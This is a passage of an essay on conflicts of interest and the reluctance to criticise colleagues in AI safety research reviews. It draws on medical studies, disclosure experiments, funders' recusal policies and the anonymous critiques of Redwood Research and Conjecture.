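Medical researchers have studied conflicts of interest for longer than anyone in AI safety, usually by asking whether experts with ties to drug companies recommend more drugs. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of earlier studies to compare documents whose authors had financial conflicts with those whose authors had none.

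| Type of document | Documents (studies) | Relative risk of a favourable recommendation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 (4) | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 (4) | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 (4) | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 (4) | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four types together | | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

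A relative risk of 1.26 means that documents with conflicts recommended the drug or device 26% more often. If 50 of 100 guidelines by authors without ties recommended a drug, about 63 of 100 by authors with ties would.

All four separate intervals include 1, which would mean no difference, so none of these results is conclusive alone. The combined interval excludes 1, but Nejstgaard and colleagues had not planned that analysis. In 15 of the 21 studies they found, the two sets of documents might also have differed in other ways, such as covering different drugs. And a company may hire experts who already like its product, in which case the payment did not cause their opinion.

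The estimate for opinion pieces is the highest, and a graded review by one person resembles an opinion piece more than a committee report. But the interval, from slightly below 1 to more than 7, is far too wide to support the conclusion that lone graders are more easily swayed than committees.

Most of the ties in AI safety reviews are professional or intellectual, and there is less medical evidence on those than on financial ties. One study in the review by Nejstgaard and colleagues found that guidelines with radiologists among their authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening (2.10, with an interval of 0.92 to 4.77). Radiologists earn money from screening, but they have also chosen a career in which they see its successes. An interpretability researcher who helps decide how much a report should recommend interpretability is in a similar position. But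 the radiology result is based on only 12 guidelines, and Nejstgaard and colleagues are not certain that non-financial conflicts influence recommendations at all.

### When a warning makes advice worse

Disclosure is the easiest remedy and the one that reviewers of AI safety research use most. It takes one sentence, and the review still benefits from the reviewer's knowledge. It works only if readers know how much to discount her advice and if disclosing the conflict doesn't change the advice she gives.

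Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that both conditions can fail. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. The researchers asked 147 students to play a game with six jars of coins, worth $18.16 on average. Students acting as estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and earned more the closer their estimates came to its value. The others, acting as advisers, could examine the jar closely and then wrote down a suggested value for an estimator.

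In one version, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The estimators learned about this conflict in only one of those two versions, from a large bold note under the suggestion.

| Average per jar | Same interests | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
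| Exaggeration (suggestion minus the adviser's own private estimate) | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration in the advice. Estimators who knew about the conflict moved about $2.50 further from the advice, but the advice had gone up by $4. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, partly by luck, because students tended to undervalue the jars. Individual guesses were so scattered that the typical error was still larger than without disclosure. Estimators also earned less, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

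Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. Advisers may have expected estimators to discount the advice and inflated it to compensate. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports the same researchers' later experiments on both mechanisms.

A second experiment in the dissertation made conditions better for the people receiving advice. Its 261 participants estimated the prices of four real houses near their university. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and advisers who had to disclose a conflict wrote the warning out by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137, and those who disclosed it suggested $255,394. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly,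 but Cain reports similar effects on earnings.

Even a reader who takes a warning seriously may not be able to ignore what she has read. Cain also describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the figure came from a person who wanted them to answer too high or too low. These warnings had no significant effect, and the students' answers still moved towards the figure.

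Reviews of AI safety research differ from these games in two ways that should reduce the harm from conflicts of interest. Graders are not paid for persuading donors to overvalue a project, and Larks had readers who remembered his earlier verdicts and could argue with him in the comments. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, but may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

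Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these experiments make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A safety researcher who overrates her friend's agenda probably believes what she writes, so she can't tell readers how much to discount her assessment.

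A useful disclosure would be specific and appear next to the judgement it affects. If a reviewer writes "The lead author is a former student of mine" beside her assessment of a paper, a donor knows to treat that assessment with care. Adding evidence that others can check is better still, because her motives then matter less.

### What the stricter remedies cost

Recusal is easy in a team with expertise to spare. Lisa Bero, one of seven co-authors on the review by Nejstgaard and colleagues, had co-written one of the studies it included, so she left it to the others to choose studies, extract data and judge the studies' quality. A lone reviewer has nobody to hand the work to. Sempere left out five grants because of conflicts, so readers got no verdict on them. Larks could not have published a review if he had recused himself from every organisation with which he might have a conflict, and he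 gave conflicts as one of his reasons for stopping.

Rules for clinical guidelines often allow some panel members to have conflicts of interest but require the chair or most of the panel to have none. This lets specialists with conflicts take part but limits their share of the votes. Such rules are hard to enforce. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* compared organisations' policies with the guidelines they published. Of 41 organisations that said most committee members must be free of conflicts, 25 (61%) had produced a guideline for which most committee members disclosed financial ties to biomedical companies.

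Those were only the ties that members had disclosed. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* looked at 45 guidelines, only one of which included a statement about conflicts. The researchers searched for ties themselves and found them for 135 of the 254 authors.

A majority rule would require at least 18 of the *International AI Safety Report*'s 34 writers to have no conflicts. Fifteen list a university as an affiliation, but a professor can hold a grant from Coefficient Giving or advise an AI company, so readers can't tell from the contributor list whether the team would pass. They could learn a good deal by searching funders' public grant records, but the secretariat could make that search unnecessary by asking every writer for a declaration and publishing the answers.

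Another approach is to include people whose interests and opinions differ, and Bengio's team partly does this. Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, are both known for doubting dramatic claims about AI. A company that wants a milder sentence about safeguards has to convince writers from groups that would prefer a harsher one, and each side has a reason to look for weak evidence in the other's case. The argument takes longer as a result, and the final sentence may be vaguer.

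Choosing reviewers with opposed interests doesn't help on questions where their interests coincide. AI companies, safety groups and professors who study AI all gain if governments think AI deserves a great deal of attention and money. A panel needs someone whose career doesn't depend on that belief to test it.

Reviewers from outside the field can judge some questions independently, but they are more useful for assessing evidence than for ranking research. A medical statistician who had never worked on a language model would quickly see why the lie detector's 94% is fragile. She would find it much harder to say which of nine papers on lie detection matters most, and somebody would have to pay for the weeks she spent learning the subject. Outsiders can also pick up insiders' opinions while learning, especially if the only people available to teach them are those whose work is under review.

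### How funders in the field handle conflicts

Grantmakers have had to write rules on conflicts of interest because they hand out money. Open Philanthropy requires each person who investigates grants to keep a list of relevant relationships, including those with relatives, close friends, romantic partners, former employers and mentors, and to update it at least once a year. Its legal team then decides whether the investigator must only disclose the relationship to the people who approve the grant, have an independent reviewer evaluate the grant too, or withdraw.

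Whether an investigator with a conflict stays involved depends partly on how strong the conflict is and partly on whether someone else could do the review. This is practical, but an investigator with a serious conflict may be more likely to stay involved when the subject is specialised and few people are qualified to review it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies more on its method for dividing money. In a 2021 round that allocated $9.6 million, evaluators declared their conflicts at the start and voted on how to treat them. An evaluator with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion, and could not fund the applicant.

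The remaining evaluators stated how valuable the first dollar to each applicant would be, how much money the applicant could use, and how quickly the value of additional money fell between those points. Software then cycled through the evaluators, each time giving $1,000 to whichever applicant that evaluator valued most at that point.

Suppose six evaluators consider a small research group, and one evaluator used to work there. Under majority voting, the application might fail if she withdrew, because the only person who understood it could no longer vote. Under the fund's method, the group needs just one enthusiastic supporter among the other five. Recusal therefore hurts an applicant's chances less, and the evaluators still hear what their colleague knows.

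The same feature makes the method vulnerable to undeclared conflicts. An evaluator who likes the group's founder, but doesn't consider him a close friend, can fund the group without persuading anyone else. Applicants and donors would struggle to notice, because only three evaluators in that round made their names public. The rules also did little about shared opinions, which nobody would have listed as a conflict of interest. More than half of the organisations' money went to groups that openly identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers, and most of the evaluators seem to have thought in similar terms.

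### The cost of losing the people who know most

Open Philanthropy defends its staff's ties partly by saying that they bring useful context and information. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund went further in a draft policy. They proposed that managers recuse themselves in only a few cases, such as a romance with an applicant that was current or had ended within the past year, and make up for this by disclosing a lot.

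One of them feared that stricter recusal would backfire. If the only manager who understood a project had to withdraw, the others would have to take her word that it was good or pass up some of the best grants. A commenter replied that applicants shouldn't lose grants because of their personal lives, and that it was the fund's job to work around the problem.

The fear of losing expertise is reasonable, but it is a stronger reason to hear from people with conflicts of interest than to let them decide. Someone who built a lie detector can explain to a reviewer how it works, supply the code and point out which questions it gets wrong. The reviewer can then run the test and write the verdict herself. This takes her longer than copying the builder's opinion, and she has to be competent enough to notice if the builder has left out the hardest questions.

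Independent checking works less well for funding recommendations. Whether a team would make good use of another $50,000 depends on things that friends and former colleagues know best, such as whether its leader finishes projects or is about to leave. An outsider can't check these things by running code. A donor has to ask people with ties to the team, and the best she can do is ask several who don't all want the same answer.

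## Reluctance to criticise colleagues in public

A reviewer with no conflict of interest may still keep a low opinion to herself because she will have to work with the people she would criticise. Larks admitted to doing this in his last review. He wrote that money and respectability had brought a lot of poor research into AI safety, including many papers that amounted to "just use ML [machine learning] to learn ethics", and that peer review was extremely bad at dealing with it. Most people ignored these papers. Larks called this a "non-aggression convention" and said he would largely keep to it, except that he would tell readers it existed, because he disliked conflict and did not want to act alone.

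### Why Larks thought silence was a mistake

Ignoring a weak paper takes little effort and annoys nobody, and Larks thought researchers in most sciences did the same. But weak papers could use up scarce funding, and enough of them could damage the field's reputation and deter talented people. The convention also depends on everyone being able to spot a weak paper. Larks doubted that everyone could, because he had several times met people he respected who admired work he considered pointless. Other people he respected had argued persuasively that work he admired was very bad, and he had learned of their opinion only by chance. A newcomer is even less likely to hear such opinions.

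Larks named no papers and did not estimate how much time people had wasted, so his argument rests on his own experience. That experience also suggests that he had misjudged some work himself and might have criticised the wrong papers. This risk is a weak reason for silence, because readers can correct a mistaken criticism once it is published. A better reason not to criticise is that hardly anyone reads most weak papers, so refuting one wastes time and may bring it more readers. Criticism is most useful when a weak result is popular.

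The person who could supply that criticism has little to gain from it. Suppose a dozen newcomers are each about to spend a month building on the lie detector, and a reviewer has seen it fail on role-playing questions. She could save them a year of work in total by publishing one paragraph. Most of them would never realise she had helped, but she would have openly criticised the detector's makers.

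### Who is uncomfortable criticising whom

Ozzie Gooen had thought Larks's reviews might be more useful than ever. He later tried to work out why people in effective altruism, including those in AI safety, find it hard to evaluate one another. He relied on anecdotes, introspection and management books, and did not try to prove that the problem was serious.

Gooen compared AI safety with global health, where criticism is easier. When GiveWell started, its staff were not friends with the people who ran the charities they evaluated. In AI safety, the evaluators and the people they evaluate, including Gooen himself, go to the same conferences. He thought Larks's reviews were strong but noticed that they gave little negative feedback.

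| Who might criticise | Whom | What holds them back, according to Gooen |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Organisations working on long-term risks | They are social peers and want to support each other |
| Researchers and applicants | Funders | There are few funders, they tend to agree, and upsetting one can feel like a lifetime ban |
| Funders and leaders | People they could fund or hire | Public criticism from someone powerful looks like bullying |
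| Members of the movement | Outside groups | They fear an aggressive reaction online |

Gooen had very rarely seen a funder criticise an organisation in public. Funders mostly signal doubt by not giving money, which tells outsiders almost nothing. For example, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy explained in a 2023 forum discussion that several academics recommended by a trusted adviser had not yet heard from the funder because emergency applications after the collapse of FTX had taken up the time, so the silence did not reflect a low opinion of them.

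He also suspected that the people who could give the best criticism mostly keep quiet because they have the most to lose, and that the loudest critics risk less and tend to know less. If so, funders who judge by public criticism will underestimate how good the private criticism is.

One commenter offered a simpler explanation for why powerful people stay silent. Managers can fire their staff, so they would gain nothing by criticising them in public, even if it didn't feel awkward. Gooen replied that many managers can't easily fire anyone. But a grantmaker can easily turn down an application, so the commenter's explanation probably fits funders better than managers. Under either explanation, other donors don't learn the funder's reasons.

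### Critics who were made welcome

Some people had a better experience. One blogger, who criticises the movement at length on *Ineffective Altruism*, wrote that its members kept sending invitations to speak at their events and often read the criticisms in full. The blogger found them more open and tolerant than many other communities, including highly educated ones, but admitted to having been frightened at times and did not want to speak for critics in other positions. Someone who disputes a movement's philosophy probably risks less than a junior researcher who criticises a neighbouring laboratory.

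Another regular critic, who has a doctorate in philosophy, found criticising stressful every time. He thought people who feel free to criticise wrongly assume that everyone else does too. He had met many people who doubted the movement's focus on the distant future but had decided, sensibly in his view, that it was unwise to say so.

A third commenter thought AI safety researchers had a different fault in that they barely engaged with criticism. The commenter cited a set of posts by a well-qualified machine learning researcher on whether models will learn to deceive their developers, which had attracted only one or two thoughtful comments. Critics may stop writing because they get no answer, even if they were never afraid to criticise.

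Gooen made an exception for research directions, which he thought AI safety researchers discussed candidly. Soares and Wentworth are examples, as is Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Hendrycks called the surge of interest in reverse-engineering models "misguided" and attributed it partly to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders. But a former OpenAI employee who told Transformer how policy, legal and communications staff vet the company's research asked not to be named because he feared professional retaliation.

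This fits Gooen's distinction, though the former employee may have worried about a contract as well as his reputation. An argument against a method can be right even if nobody was incompetent, but if a critic writes that an organisation of fifteen people wastes its money, all fifteen will take it personally.

### Anonymous critiques of two organisations

*Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs*, a series that began in 2023, made this kind of criticism public. Its writers used the pseudonym Omega because they thought signing their names would be professionally unwise. They chose organisations that had received more than $10 million a year and had little outside evaluation. Like Larks, they worried that newcomers never heard what insiders said in private.

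The anonymous critics started with Redwood Research, a non-profit that does technical safety work, and showed it a draft. They argued that Redwood had too few experienced machine learning researchers, produced too little for its money and burned out its staff. They wrote that it had 3.5 times the funding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI but not 3.5 times the output. That ratio seems to include the third of Redwood's money that went on a shared office for other groups. Without the office, Redwood had about $6.6 million a year, 2.2 times the centre's roughly $3 million. Readers can check this calculation without knowing who wrote the critique.

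Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, replied under his own name. He shared many of the concerns and agreed that output was too low, partly because of poor management, but he disagreed on important points. When a commenter used the larger funding figure, he pointed out that it included the office, and the writers made this clearer in the text.

The writers had also called it "wholly unsurprising" that Redwood failed to train a language model never to write about people getting hurt. Hundreds of researchers had already failed at similar problems. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, replied that any ambitious project that fails looks doomed in hindsight. He also vouched for the ability of one of Redwood's leaders, and some of the critique's contributors changed their minds about that person.

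Larks also objected to the writers' report that more than ten people felt social pressure to defer or to act in a certain way in the shared office. Larks argued that this was too broad to mean anything, because every organisation expects people to act in certain ways, such as wiping down the exercise machines. The writers then explained that people felt they had to agree with funders and senior researchers, for example over lunch. They also removed a complaint about flirting after learning that the incident had happened elsewhere.

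The discussion therefore improved the critique, but only after publication, and people who had read the first version may never have seen the corrections.

The second critique was about Conjecture, a for-profit company in London, and led to a more bitter argument. The writers called its research low quality and questioned its chief executive's trustworthiness, partly on the word of people who had asked for confidentiality. Conjecture's response appeared with the critique. One commenter complained that, because the sources were confidential, readers had only each side's word to go on.

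Other parts of the dispute were easier to judge. Conjecture had written in a review of its own mistakes that it spent too much effort on polish and legibility, whereas the critics found many of its posts hard to understand, which anyone can check by reading them. Some commenters thought it unfair to judge a young company making risky bets. The critics answered that $10 million pays for 33 years of one person's work at $300,000 a year, enough to try several approaches. Omega did revise its advice about working at Conjecture after readers questioned it.

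*Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* accepts anonymity for whistleblowing and very sensitive subjects, but argues that people generally have a right to face their accusers. It points out that anonymous writers who urge an organisation to stop hiring or raising money until it answers them could easily abuse that power. The objection is serious because a rival for the same grants could write such a critique. The anonymous writers themselves warned readers not to assume they had nothing to gain.

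Writing critiques was painful even under a pseudonym. In *Omega's Shortform*, Omega describes how one of the two writers spent many weekends on the Conjecture critique and then took the hostile comments hard. The writer felt that people forgot there was a person behind the pseudonym, and the two took a short break from writing critiques. A commenter who strongly disagreed with both critiques still hoped to see more, and had been thinking of publishing a separate list of concerns about Conjecture.

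### Asking researchers what has gone wrong

Interviewers can get criticism by asking for it. McLean interviewed 17 people for FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, between March 2023 and February 2024 (*Big Picture AI Safety*, 2024). One standard question was whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes.

Many people answered bluntly under their own names. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's founder, said that the community's record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world". Adrià Garriga-Alonso thought Wentworth's research was unlikely to help with safety, and Evan Hubinger thought Conjecture had handled its public outreach badly. They may have been willing to name people and organisations because they were answering a question that others got too, and so didn't have to raise the criticism unprompted.

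Answers like these are usually too short to settle a disagreement. Garriga-Alonso's quoted reason was that theory-only projects had not worked well in the past and the current ones would not either. Wentworth would need more than that to write a useful reply. McLean also reports many complaints only as a count, so readers can't ask the people who made them to explain.

The sample is another weakness. McLean looked for people with varied opinions and backgrounds, preferred senior ones, and took those who were easy to reach. Many of them criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available to answer. Hubinger did defend MIRI's theoretical research as the best anyone could do before capable models existed. Nine of the 17 interviewees complained that the field relied too much on abstract argument. The other eight may have agreed, because not every subject came up in every interview.

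### The same reluctance in another field

Larks was probably right that AI safety is not unusual in this. In *Only positive reinforcement for researchers in some fields*, Jessica describes much the same habit among academics who study how people use computers and read charts. She and a more senior colleague were discussing a talk one of them was preparing and considered mentioning a weakness in some well-known work, but the colleague said, "We can't do that anymore." Another time, the colleague had a frank exchange with a professor after a seminar and thought nothing of it, but students in the audience seemed to find it embarrassing.

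An economist replied that this sounded very foreign, because economists expect harsh questions. Someone who had moved from physics to economics said he thought he was asking his wife, a chemist, gentle questions during her practice talk until she swore at him fifteen minutes in. Another commenter was less impressed with economics and thought critics in the field mostly attacked rival schools, so a field's criticism can be harsh without being accurate.

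These are anecdotes, but they suggest that the field's small size and few funders only partly explain the reluctance. Jessica blames the belief that open criticism makes a field look unsuccessful and drives away junior researchers. One commenter had seen seminar series at the same university develop different cultures, and thought that asking questions felt natural when many people did it regularly.

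### What open criticism can cost

Another person in that discussion pointed out that there are far more good candidates than academic jobs, so even accurate, well-meant criticism can end someone's career. Someone replied that perhaps such a career should end, since students and taxpayers deserve good work for their money. But critics are often wrong. A referee had recently called a third commenter's paper "shoddy", objecting that the data were not normally distributed. The paper used linear regression, which assumes that the errors are normally distributed, not the data, and this is usually the least important of its assumptions.

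Reviewers who criticise colleagues may also lose access to information. Gooen thought that leaders share information with a community only to the extent that they trust its members not to use it against them. Larks relied on answers from organisations and showed drafts to about twenty of them. If he had attacked their weakest papers every year, some might have stopped replying. But harsh criticism doesn't always end cooperation. Redwood and Conjecture both commented on drafts of very critical articles about themselves, though they may have done so because the articles were going to appear anyway.

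Some effective altruism funders have offered prizes to encourage criticism. One sceptic objected that people inside the movement judge these contests, so entrants write what the judges will like, and those who lose get nothing for their work. Prizes also don't help critics who mainly fear offending a future employer.

### Measuring what people hold back

Testimony can't show how common this reluctance is, since people who keep quiet at work may keep quiet on a forum too. *Prestige Tax* (James-Hartree, 2026) invites junior staff at AI safety organisations to take an anonymous survey about what they keep to themselves and why, including technical disagreements and criticism of the organisation. The post dates from April 2026 and reports no results.

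The invitation tells people, before they answer, that silence is probably a serious problem in AI safety, and cites a study in which 85% of employees had withheld important information from supervisors. People who feel silenced are more likely to respond to such an appeal, so any results may overstate the problem. The survey is about what junior staff say inside their own organisations, so it may not show how freely they would criticise another group in public.

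An experiment could test whether reviewers soften their criticism when they are named. Someone could send the same ten safety papers to forty researchers and tell half of them, chosen at random, that their names would appear on their reviews. A person who didn't know which reviews were signed could then count the faults mentioned in each and note how plainly the reviewer described them. If the signed reviews mentioned fewer faults, or described them more mildly, reluctance to criticise colleagues would be the likely reason. The organiser would also need to record how many people in each half refused to take part, because the researchers most worried about offending colleagues would probably drop out when they learned they had to sign.
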